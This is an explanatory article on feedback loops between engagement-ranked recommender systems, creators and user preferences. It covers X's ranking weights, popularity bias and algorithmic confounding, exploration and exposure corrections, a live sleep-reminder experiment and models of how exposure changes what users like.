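# Feedback loops between recommendation, content creation and user preferences on engagement platforms

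## How an engagement-ranked feed works and where the loop closes

A recommender is the software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user. TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X each run one that ranks items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Users can respond only to what they see, and their responses shape the next round of predictions. Creators, from occasional posters to news organisations, notice what reached an audience and make more content like it, which completes the feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes recommended content as the overwhelming majority of what users consume.

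*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how feeds changed. Early Facebook and Twitter users saw what the accounts they followed had posted. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person through the network. On an algorithmic feed such as TikTok's main page, the recommender can pick from almost anything on the platform, and following matters much less. Researchers usually compare engagement-ranked feeds with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. There was a practical case for ranking, as Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

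A platform's owners want advertising revenue and users who come back. Neither goal helps software choose which of two videos to show someone, because nobody can trace that single choice to its effect months later. Engagement can be measured immediately for every item, and Narayanan argues that this is why it became the proxy for everything else the company cares about.

### One request, from start to finish

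X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to follow because it has published much of its recommender's code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through the 2025 version. X released newer code in May and August 2026. The numbers differ between versions, but the broad sequence is the same.

Opening the For You page, X's main feed, sets off a search for candidates. The 2025 version gathered about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, according to the documentation that X (2026) published in May, one neural network turns the user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers. Another network does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. De Pasquale and colleagues give the general form:

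s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Here p_u is the user's list, q_i is the item's list, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The list p_u is an example of an "inferred preference", the recommender's estimate of what a user likes, based on past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

A ranking model then estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining candidate, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. Bekavac and Mayer counted 15 such predictions in the 2025 code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty. The model bases its predictions on how similar users treated similar posts. These predictions are useful in aggregate, over millions of showings, but not very accurate for any one person. In 2023, Narayanan put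 the share of recommendations that draw any engagement below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

The software then collapses the predictions into one number per post:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

People at the company set the weights, as Facebook's engineers did in their 2018 ranking change, and their choices strongly affect the ranking. In an invented example, a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 2 and a share 3, and has two candidates for the same user, a recipe video and a rant about parking.

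| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score, comment weight 2 | Score, comment weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe video | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Parking rant | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

With a comment weight of 2, the recipe ranks first. With a weight of 4, the rant does, and the two tie at exactly 3. The user's tastes and the model's predictions about her are the same in both columns. The order changed only because someone edited the comment weight in a configuration file.

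In August 2026 X's file weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 5 and a report at −234, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), by the Russian technology journalist Alexander Antipov (2026). The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already collected, so the many people who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. The report weight is large so that reports affect the score even though they are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a thousandth of that chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 and the report term subtracts about 0.012.

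Several adjustments follow the sum. In the August code, JOPR found, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75%. One post from a little-known author can get a lift to around the fifteenth place, and another step thins out posts that resemble each other too closely. The software selects 50 posts and shows 35, because late safety checks will knock some out. What the user finally sees is her exposure. (The word also works from the item's side, for the showings an item receives.)

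Then the platform records what she does. Most of the record is implicit, such as how long she watched and where she stopped scrolling. Narayanan cites YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches instead of thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more completed watches. He also estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

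The loop closes in two ways. The user's latest actions enter the history that the model uses at the next request, so her feed can change the same day without any change to the model. Retraining updates the model on newly recorded engagement, which also changes the feeds of other people who behave as she does.

### Who adapts, and how fast

De Pasquale and colleagues treat the recommender, the user and the creator as three coupled systems. Each has an internal state x, which changes over time, and an output y, which the others can observe. For the user they write:

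x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

where r(t) is what the recommender shows at time t. In words, what a user likes tomorrow depends on what she likes today and what she saw today, and so does what she clicks. The recommender's state is its model, and its output is exposure. A creator's state might be a working sense of what succeeds, and the output is content.

The recommender shows content to users and receives data on their engagement. It also gives creators reach, and they add new content to the pool of candidates. Users and creators interact directly through comments and follows. Users affect one another even without contact, because the model predicts each user's behaviour from that of the others.

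The recommender adapts the fastest of the three. According to JOPR, X's August code can reuse a scored pool of posts for three minutes after a request; after that, new behaviour can change the result. Retraining takes longer, and engineers decide when to do it. They also change the weights by hand. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, the commentator Peter Mick reported that the "not interested" weight had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and the like weight from 0.5 to 0.708. Creators can adapt only as fast as they can make the next item, which takes minutes for a joke and months for a documentary.

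Users clearly adapt slowly in some ways. Narayanan reports that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a two-week experiment would have been misleading about the long-term effect. It is much less certain how quickly users' tastes change, if they change at all.

### What a click does and does not reveal

Arguments about feeds often conflate engagement, inferred preference, actual preference and welfare. An example from Narayanan shows the differences. A TikTok user swipes past a doctor recommending a flu shot because she does not look like his idea of a doctor, and lingers on an angry video, which he later regrets. The lingering is engagement. The recommender's revised estimate that he likes angry videos is an inferred preference. His actual preference is what he likes or wants, which on reflection may well be fewer angry videos.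 His welfare is how well his life goes, and the flu shot might have served it better than anything he wanted to watch.

People can engage with content they do not prefer, and they can also want what is bad for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, list treating behaviour as preference among the recurring faults of research in this area.

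Preference drift is any change over time in what a user actually likes or wants, whatever its cause. For example, a user's preferences may drift because she moves house, makes new friends and takes up climbing. Induced preference shift is the part of that drift caused by the recommender's choices. Claiming that it occurred means claiming that the same person's preferences would have been different if she had seen a different feed over the same months. A viewing log that shows a growing taste for climbing videos does not establish this. The log would look much the same if her friends had caused the change, or if her tastes had stayed the same and the recommender had got better at finding them. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, as when someone who enjoys celebrity gossip wishes she didn't.

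### Three ways to lose variety

The complaint that feeds make culture more uniform, or homogenise it, needs the same care, because "homogenisation" covers three different losses.

One user's consumption can become less varied, as when a person who used to watch cookery, football and history ends up watching only football. This is a fall in individual diversity. Different users can also come to watch the same things. A related term, collective diversity, describes how evenly the consumption of all users together is spread over the available items. Creators can also produce less varied work. Narayanan suggests a possible case on TikTok, where videos under 15 seconds still dominated after the platform lifted its length limit, perhaps because viewers finish short videos more often and the recommender rewards finishing.

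Individual and collective diversity need not move together. If a thousand users each watch videos about a single hobby, and no two share a hobby, individual diversity is as low as it can get and collective diversity is high. If the feed then gives them all the same mixed list of fifty hits, individual diversity rises, but collective diversity falls because everyone is watching the same things. A study that finds the first change is therefore compatible with one that finds the second.

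### Why study the loop link by link

Public debate about feeds has mostly used three other phrases: filter bubble, echo chamber and rabbit hole. Stray and colleagues think researchers should stop building studies around these terms, and their survey of definitions supports this view well. Eli Pariser, who popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, meant a separate universe of information for each person. A 2019 definition describes a group whose members prefer to talk to one another, which doesn't require a recommender. One team measured how much of people's news browsing went to sites opposed to their politics, while another measured the average political slant of YouTube's recommendations. A platform could contain a filter bubble by one of these measures but not the other, and both findings could be correct.

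Their alternative is to measure what users engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think, and to test whether each affects the next. If there is a loop, engagement changes what the recommender shows, which changes users' beliefs or tastes, which in turn change engagement. Any of these links could fail its test. To study a suspected drift towards violent extremism on a video site, they would score every video for extremity with a classifier and measure users' sympathies by survey. A browser extension could then engage with extreme videos in the background, to see how far the recommendations follow. To test the effect on beliefs, researchers would add videos to what people see. All the experiments need to use the same measures, because otherwise their results cannot be combined. They thought the field had this problem in 2023, with some evidence for every link, though the effects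 were often small or dependent on context, and no demonstration of the full loop.

One weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak, however strongly the recommender responds to clicks. Suppose engagement with some type of content rises by one unit, and a fraction a of that rise carries over into exposure, a fraction b of the added exposure into taste, and a fraction c of the added taste into engagement. One trip round the loop then adds abc units of engagement. If the fractions stay constant and abc is below one, repeated trips bring the total rise to 1/(1 − abc) units. With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the loop increases the original rise by about 4%. With all three at 0.8, it roughly doubles it. Engineers directly control only the recommender's response to clicks, as Stray and colleagues point out; the other two links depend on human psychology and on everything else in people's lives.

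The framework from Stray and colleagues seems too narrow because it treats a loop as of interest only if it changes what users think, although that is reasonable if the worry is radicalisation. A recommender's results can influence its later recommendations even while every user's tastes stay fixed, and this would still affect creators. Narayanan describes how a post that is 10% more engaging than its rival may end up with a hundred times the reach. Stray and colleagues mention creators as a second-order effect, but a full account has to include how reach affects what creators make and how that affects what is available to recommend.

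A loop does not run forever, even where abc exceeds one. Users have only so many hours a day to scroll, many recommenders force some variety into the feed, and users still hear from friends, family and other media. An experiment could measure how far people move before the process settles, and whether that takes one trip round the loop or many.

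## How a recommender learns from data that its own choices produced

The loop can distort a feed even if nobody's tastes change, because a platform can record responses only to items it showed. A user's failure to click on football videos she scrolls past every day suggests that she doesn't like them, but if she has never been shown a pottery video, her history contains no evidence about whether she likes pottery. A model that treats missing clicks as a sign of dislike in both cases will keep pottery out of her feed, so the platform will never collect the clicks that would correct the mistake.

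### Two genres, equally liked

Suppose a user likes cookery and travel videos equally and clicks on 10% of the videos she sees of each kind. By chance, her first 1,000 videos are 600 cookery and 400 travel, so she clicks on 60 cookery and 40 travel videos. A system that compares click rates finds 10% for both and moves to an even split, but one that compares click counts ranks cookery well above travel.

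The damage from counting clicks depends on how strongly the ranking favours the leading genre. If each genre's exposure is proportional to its clicks, she gets 60/40 again and, apart from chance, will keep getting it, so the loop neither worsens nor corrects the accidental imbalance. Real rankings usually favour the leader more strongly, since only the highest-scoring items reach the screen. The table shows what happens if exposure is proportional to the square of the previous round's clicks.

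| Round | Cookery shown | Travel shown | Cookery clicks | Travel clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 998 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

By the fifth round, her clicks look like those of someone who loves cookery and has no interest in travel. The recommender's estimate of her preference has become extreme, although her actual preference has not changed.

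Large platforms mostly use less crude methods than this. X's ranking model predicts the probability that a user will respond to a post, which is closer to a rate than to a count. But rates can also be misleading when they are based on very little data. If travel had started with ten showings instead of 400, there would be a 35% chance of no clicks. The measured rate would then be zero, and a system that always picked the option with the highest measured rate would never show travel again.

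A model can also be too optimistic when it has little data. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, checked predictions on the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For categories that a user had not seen recently, the ranking model predicted 15% more clicks than users made, compared with 4% more for familiar categories. They attribute this to the model relying on how a category's typical audience behaves when it lacks evidence about a particular user, who is less interested than that audience. Even so, unfamiliar categories made up only 6.2% of what users saw.

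### Popularity and confounded taste

The same process can run across a whole platform. An item that gets early clicks gets more exposure, which brings more clicks. Researchers call the result popularity reinforcement or popularity bias. A survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), cites several simulations in which popular items gained and unpopular ones lost each time the loop repeated. A thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), describes a simulation that ran for 20 rounds on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. The recommendations became concentrated on popular films and covered fewer films overall. In similar simulations, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) found that the loop generally affected users in a minority group more strongly. This makes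 sense if the majority's clicks dominate the data.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave the name "algorithmic confounding" to the error that arises when a platform models users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. A user's taste affects what she clicks on today directly, and also indirectly, because her past clicks affect what the recommender shows her. A model that ignores the recommender's influence attributes clicks to her taste even when they resulted partly from an item's place in the feed.

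To see what this does over time, they simulated 100 users whose utility from each item never changed. On average, a user knew 98% of an item's utility in advance. At each step she chose the item with the highest value of

known utility × n^(−0.8)

where n is the item's place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place therefore had to be worth about six times as much to her as the top item before she would choose it. Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true utilities. They measured how far similar users' choices overlapped, and subtracted the overlap under ideal recommendations.

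When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then fell back to the ideal level. When they were retrained at every step, all four pushed the overlap above the ideal and it kept growing, without a matching gain in utility. The users who did worst relative to the ideal generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. The overlap here clearly didn't come from people acquiring the same tastes.

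The result held under different assumptions about how strongly position affects choice. Other assumptions are less realistic. For example, every simulated user chooses exactly one item at each step, so nobody gets bored and closes the app. The simulation shows that retraining can cause this distortion even when users' tastes stay fixed, but we can't use it to estimate how large the distortion is on YouTube.

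Confounding also affects tests of recommenders. Researchers often hide part of a platform's click data and check which algorithm predicts it best. Chaney and colleagues point out that this method favours algorithms resembling the one running when users made those clicks. A platform could therefore use the test scores to justify replacing its recommender with a near copy.

The term "degenerate feedback loop" comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, and it describes something more drastic. In their model a user has an interest μ_t(a) in each item a at time t, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. Her interest changes in response to what she sees. In a simple version, it rises by a fixed step when she clicks on the item and falls by the same step when she skips it. Writing μ_t for all her interests together, the loop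 is weakly degenerate if, with probability one,

lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

This means that her interests will at some point move beyond any fixed distance from where they started, though they may come back. It is strongly degenerate if the ordinary limit is infinite, in which case her interests move away and don't return.

Whether this happens depends on what the recommender keeps showing and how she responds. Suppose it shows one item indefinitely. If her clicks were coin flips, her interest would eventually pass any limit but keep returning to the middle, so the loop would be only weakly degenerate. If she is more likely to click the more interested she is, each click raises the chance of the next one, so her interest tends to move away from the middle and the loop is strongly degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated five algorithms and found that random exploration and a growing pool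 of items slowed the process. In this model, unlike in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, the user's actual interests change, and the simple version has no effect such as boredom to pull them back.

### What exploration repairs

Exploration means showing users some items whose appeal is uncertain, to learn whether they like them. In the cookery and travel example, the platform could reserve 5% of showings for travel. It would then get about five clicks from every 50 travel videos shown, enough over a few rounds to reveal the 10% click rate. But a system that still compared total clicks rather than click rates would continue to favour cookery, which would have 95 clicks to travel's five.

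Some of these showings will be worse than what they replaced. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, argue that standard experiments measure this harm but miss much of the benefit. A normal A/B test gives two random groups of users different versions of the software, but both groups draw on the same pool of videos. If users in the exploring group help the recommender discover a good video, the comparison group gets it too. The researchers, working at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users, therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would explore 5% of the videos.

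One group's feed had slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had received enough positive responses, and then competed normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos went on to reach each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million further positive responses. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues removed random parts of the pool of videos from users' feeds. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that enlarging the pool would make users more satisfied. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes from shrinking the pool, and they accept that the benefit may level off.

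Some forms of exploration work better than others. When Fan and colleagues added random videos from unfamiliar categories to Taobao's feed, the number of categories users discovered rose by 0.12% and video views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. Discovered categories rose by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62% when they instead added videos that the ranking model had scored highly during the previous 30 days but that had never appeared in the user's feed.

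This fix is clever and takes few resources, but it solves only part of the original problem, because a genre that the model wrongly scores low will never enter the recycled pool. The experiment also counted a category as discovered if the user had not seen it for 15 days, so some discoveries may have been old interests.

### Correcting for exposure

Another approach is to change how the model uses the data it already has. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the user would see the item. In the first round of the example, cookery's 60 clicks become 60/0.6 = 100 and travel's 40 become 40/0.4 = 100, which removes cookery's false lead.

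By the fifth round this is much harder. Travel gets 0.2% of exposure, so one click counts as 500, and the whole estimate depends on whether she happens to make that click. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) describes a method that caps the weights to reduce this variance, but capping also reintroduces some of the bias. The platform must also know the exposure probabilities. If a genre's probability is zero, there are no clicks to reweight, and only exploration can produce them.

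Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in a preliminary test and found that it could both raise utility and reduce the excess overlap. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, instead adjust for the recommender's earlier predictions. Those predictions determined what users saw, so accounting for them helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the tastes that led to it.

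YouTube uses a simpler correction. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people rate familiar things more highly, so a model trained on their ratings keeps recommending familiar things. The correction divides each video's predicted rating by the average prediction for videos equally familiar to the user. A video from a favourite channel that scores 0.8 where 0.8 is typical ends up with 1. A video from an unknown channel that scores 0.5 where 0.4 is typical gets 1.25 and ranks higher. In live tests, novel videos took a larger share of watch time and total watch time held steady. The drawback is that people often return to a channel because they like it, so the division also removes some real preference.

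### The sleep-reminder experiment

Much of the evidence on these distortions comes from simulations. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, attributes this to practical obstacles. Few outside researchers can get the data, and an experiment on a live platform means modifying a huge software system at some risk to revenue. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, had a rare chance to study a live platform, a Chinese short-video service with over 400 million daily users.

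Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each user's boost ended once a clip had appeared in their feed, so it added at most one video per person. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group.

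The treated group's use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%, and its total use by 2.18%. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. If the reminders account for the whole difference, people who received one because of the boost used the app at night almost twice as much as they otherwise would have. The treated group's night use was still 6.9% higher than the control group's a week after the campaign, and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Its total use remained just under 1% higher until the sixth week, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant.

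The experiment looks sound. It found no effect on users who never opened the app at night during the campaign, or on live-stream viewing, which the ranking change didn't touch. The estimates may be too low, because the recommender pools data across users, so the control group's feeds may also have changed a little.

Luo and colleagues think that the platform had underestimated many users' taste for celebrity content, and had not found out because it showed them too little of it. In their model, the platform starts with an estimate m₀ of a taste whose true value is θ. On average, new data change the estimate to

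m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Because updating is costly, the platform changes its recommendations only if m differs from m₀ by more than a threshold Δ. Estimates closer to m₀ than this lie in the "inaction zone".

For example, let m₀ = 0.2, θ = 0.6 and Δ = 0.1. If ordinary browsing gives ω = 0.1, the estimate rises by only 0.04 and the feed does not change. If responses to the clips raise ω to 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.2, and the feed changes and stays changed after the campaign ends. The threshold Δ stands in for the various reasons a platform might not act on weak signals, and Luo and colleagues did not measure it.

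On this reading, the campaign revealed a taste that users already had. The rival reading is that it created one, or at least started a new habit. Luo and colleagues' best evidence for their view is how the feeds changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher in relative terms, the share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained had generally appeared often in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. They argue that if the clips had worked as advertising, users should also have become more willing to watch those particular categories. Instead, the proportion of recommended videos that users played rose in most of the 38 categories, with no clear relation to celebrity content. They attribute this to the recommender getting better at choosing videos within each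 category.

But viewing would also rise generally if the clips had made people keener on the feed as a whole, which Luo and colleagues say they "cannot fully exclude". They note that live-stream viewing did not change, which is evidence against a stronger attachment to the whole app but not against a stronger attachment to short videos. Their model also implies the largest effect among users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the platform had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

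Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% on a share of about 2%, much less than gaming did, which is surprising if the campaign had uncovered a hidden taste for celebrities. The feeds might also have changed because people were staying up later. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so if gaming and anime do well at 2 a.m., more night use would shift feeds toward them, whatever the reason people were up late.

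The short clips telling people to go to bed still seem somewhat more likely to have revealed an existing taste for gaming videos than to have created a lasting one, though neither is an effect one would expect from such a clip. Neither explanation implies that users were better off, since Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or satisfaction.

A follow-up could show the clips to two groups but stop the recommender from updating its estimates of one group's tastes when the campaign begins. If night use stayed high only in the group whose estimates kept updating, the lasting effect would depend on what the recommender had learned. If it stayed high in both, the users themselves would have changed. To find out whether the taste came before the clips, researchers would also have to measure it before the campaign, for instance by offering some users a free choice of celebrity videos.

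## How exposure can change what a user likes

The sleep-reminder experiment left open whether the celebrity clips revealed a taste or created one. Psychologists have found several ways that exposure to something can change how much a person likes it. Most of their experiments use songs, pictures or smells and last for minutes or days, so they are better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are on a feed.

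### Familiarity and boredom

People often like something more simply because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022) reviews the experiments most similar to recommendation. In one, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in various shapes. Each additional showing of a shape raised its rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

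The effect depends on timing and on how much people liked the item at first. *When twice is better than once* reports that liking rose when other items came between the repetitions, but not when the repetition followed immediately. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled odours over several sessions. Their ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but stayed the same for unpleasant and very pleasant ones. A study of faces covered in The Psychologist found no effect, though its researchers suspected that people are reluctant to judge a stranger by face alone.

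Too much repetition causes boredom. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten showings reliably produce a mere exposure effect, but 30 or more can reverse it for some kinds of material. Boredom can also set in much faster. In experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's happiness with a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and their happiness with paintings fell about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

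Streaming data show both effects in ordinary use. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) studied 125,000 users of the music service Deezer who had each come across a newly released track 40 times within two months. They counted a listen of at least 30 seconds as interest. Interest peaked at about the twelfth encounter and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most people already knew, interest only declined.

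The initial rise was small. The fitted curve, which matches the data only roughly, puts the chance of listening at about 79% on the second encounter, 79.5% on the twelfth and 75% on the fortieth. The listeners were also mostly fans, since few other people would play a new song 40 times. In a later dataset, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, found that people who played a song between 5 and 16 times in total lost interest from the start. Only those who played it more often showed the initial rise. Grouping people by total plays partly builds in that result, because anyone whose interest fell early would have stopped listening.

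### Learning, habit and choice

Some things become enjoyable only once a person understands them. Someone who has watched twenty chess videos can follow a game she wouldn't have understood before. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes research suggesting that repeated viewing is a form of learning, which people find rewarding. Simple works take less time to learn, so people may get bored of them sooner.

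People also learn what they like by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models this process and shows that narrow exposure teaches people little about their own tastes. If every comedy clip in a user's feed has loud music, she cannot tell whether she enjoys the comedy or the music. She would learn more from one quiet comedy clip than from another ten loud ones. Strictly speaking, she is discovering a taste rather than changing it, but either way, what she later wants depends on what the recommender shows her.

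Habit is harder to classify. The closest laboratory research is on operant conditioning, in which people or animals repeat actions that brought a reward. In an experiment on online shopping, many people switched to whichever of two shops offered better terms, such as cheaper delivery. Curmei and colleagues point out that this research concerns behaviour, so applying it to preferences takes an extra assumption. A user may open an app forty times a day without liking it any more than before. In the sleep-reminder case, Luo and colleagues argue against habit as the explanation because it would have repeated users' old viewing patterns instead of changing them.

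People may also come to like things because they chose them. Psychologists have studied this since a 1956 paper by Jack Brehm, one of several on the subject that *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two of them and then rate them again. If they rate the chosen item higher the second time, the choice may have changed their taste. But first ratings are imprecise, so they may have already preferred that item, and it is similarly hard to tell from click data whether a choice changed a preference or only revealed it.

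### Other people, follows and resistance

A feed also shows users what other people seem to approve of. A thousand likes on a joke may suggest that one's friends would laugh at it too. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model this influence mathematically, with each person's opinion moving partly towards the average opinion of her contacts. They assume the strength of this influence rather than measuring it. In their model, a user who ignores every recommendation can still change her mind, because the recommendations her friends watch can change their opinions, which then influence hers.

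Following an account can make a brief interest last. A user who follows a running coach in January may still see the coach's posts in June. Seeing the posts over several months can change her taste through familiarity and learning, even if the follow itself does not, and the spacing between posts seems to help.

Users can also resist recommendations. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (2016) compares recommendations to advice, which people ignore or resent when the adviser has misunderstood them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider a user who notices her opinions drifting and reduces her probability of clicking whenever her opinion is more than a set distance from where it began. If the feed and her friends both stay far enough from her original view, that probability eventually falls to zero.

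The model also assumes that people tend to return to their original opinions. Suppose a user has no contacts, and her next opinion is 50% her original one, 30% her current one and 20% whatever she has just watched. She starts at 0 and the feed always shows her content at 1. If she watches everything, her opinion settles at about 0.29. If she then stops watching, it goes back to 0. She can resist the feed this way only if she remembers what she used to think, which is difficult when opinions change slowly.

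### One step of biased assimilation

Mathematical models let researchers work out what such effects would do over hundreds of recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule called biased assimilation: people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A list of numbers p represents the user's actual taste, and another list q represents the item. Both have length 1, so p · q measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. After she sees the item, her taste becomes

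p + η(p · q)q, divided by its own length

where η is the rate at which she changes.

Let the first number stand for cookery and the second for travel. A user at (0.8, 0.6) sees a pure cookery video, (1, 0), and η is 0.2. Her agreement with the video is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to her first number, giving (0.96, 0.6). Dividing this list by its length, about 1.132, gives (0.848, 0.530), so her agreement with the video rises from 0.8 to 0.848.

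Each further showing divides the ratio of her travel number to her cookery number by 1.2. After ten showings in total, her agreement is 0.993. A user who started at (−0.8, 0.6), disliking cookery, would dislike it more after one showing, moving to (−0.848, 0.530).

This means a recommender can take any item a user likes slightly and keep showing it until she likes it a lot, so it doesn't have to find the item that suits her best. With η at 0.2, agreement that starts at 0.1 passes 0.9 after 17 showings. The recommender's predictions would then look accurate because the repeated showings had changed her preferences to match them.

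Earlier work on this rule found that a population splits into two opposed camps if everyone sees the same content. Dean and Morgenstern find that when recommendations are personalized, users instead come to prefer whichever items the recommender keeps showing them. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". For example, a thousand people with slightly different tastes in cooking could all end up wanting the same cooking video, while other groups come to prefer other items.

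They also show how a recommender could avoid changing a user's taste. It should randomly mix items from different sides of her current taste, in proportions that make their pulls on her taste cancel out. Repeatedly showing the closest available item would still pull her taste towards that item. The recommender must know her initial taste and have a suitable range of items. Their guarantee also assumes that people become less impressionable over time, because otherwise her taste keeps fluctuating.

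### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model a recommender that learns as the user changes. It gives each item a score s, and predicts that she will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Items with higher scores are more likely to appear. The main assumption is that her actual probability of liking an item is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

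actual probability = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The drift function r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²) has the same sign as the item's score s. The factor a(s) keeps the result between 0 and 1; it is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones.

For example, at a score of 0.5 the recommender predicts a 62% chance that she will like an item. If γ is 0.5, the actual chance is 79%. She therefore likes more items than predicted, and the recommender raises the score, but by assumption her actual chance of liking the item is then higher than the new prediction too. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently varied set of items, the scores stay unchanged only if they are all zero. From any other starting point they move away from zero, and the list of numbers that represents the user in the recommender keeps growing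 in magnitude.

In simulations with artificial items, films and songs, a user's probability of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1. Recommendations concentrated on items similar to those the user had seemed to like at the start. Both effects were stronger for more impressionable users.

The proof shows that amplification never stops, but not that it stays fast. At a score of 2, the same formula gives a prediction of 88.1% and an actual probability of 88.6%, so the recommender has only 0.5 percentage points left to correct. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of the process as an open question.

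Curmei and colleagues object, more basically, that in this model the recommender's estimate directly determines what the user likes. If an engineer changed the estimate in the database, the user's tastes would change even if she had seen nothing new. A more realistic model would let the estimate affect her only through what she sees.

### Attempts to limit amplification

Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated ways to stop a recommender from amplifying objectionable content. Removing most of this content did not help much. Even when it made up only 0.1% of all items, users with some initial interest became increasingly likely to see it, and borderline items helped lead the recommender to it. Making the recommender update its estimates more slowly worked better because feeds stayed more varied.

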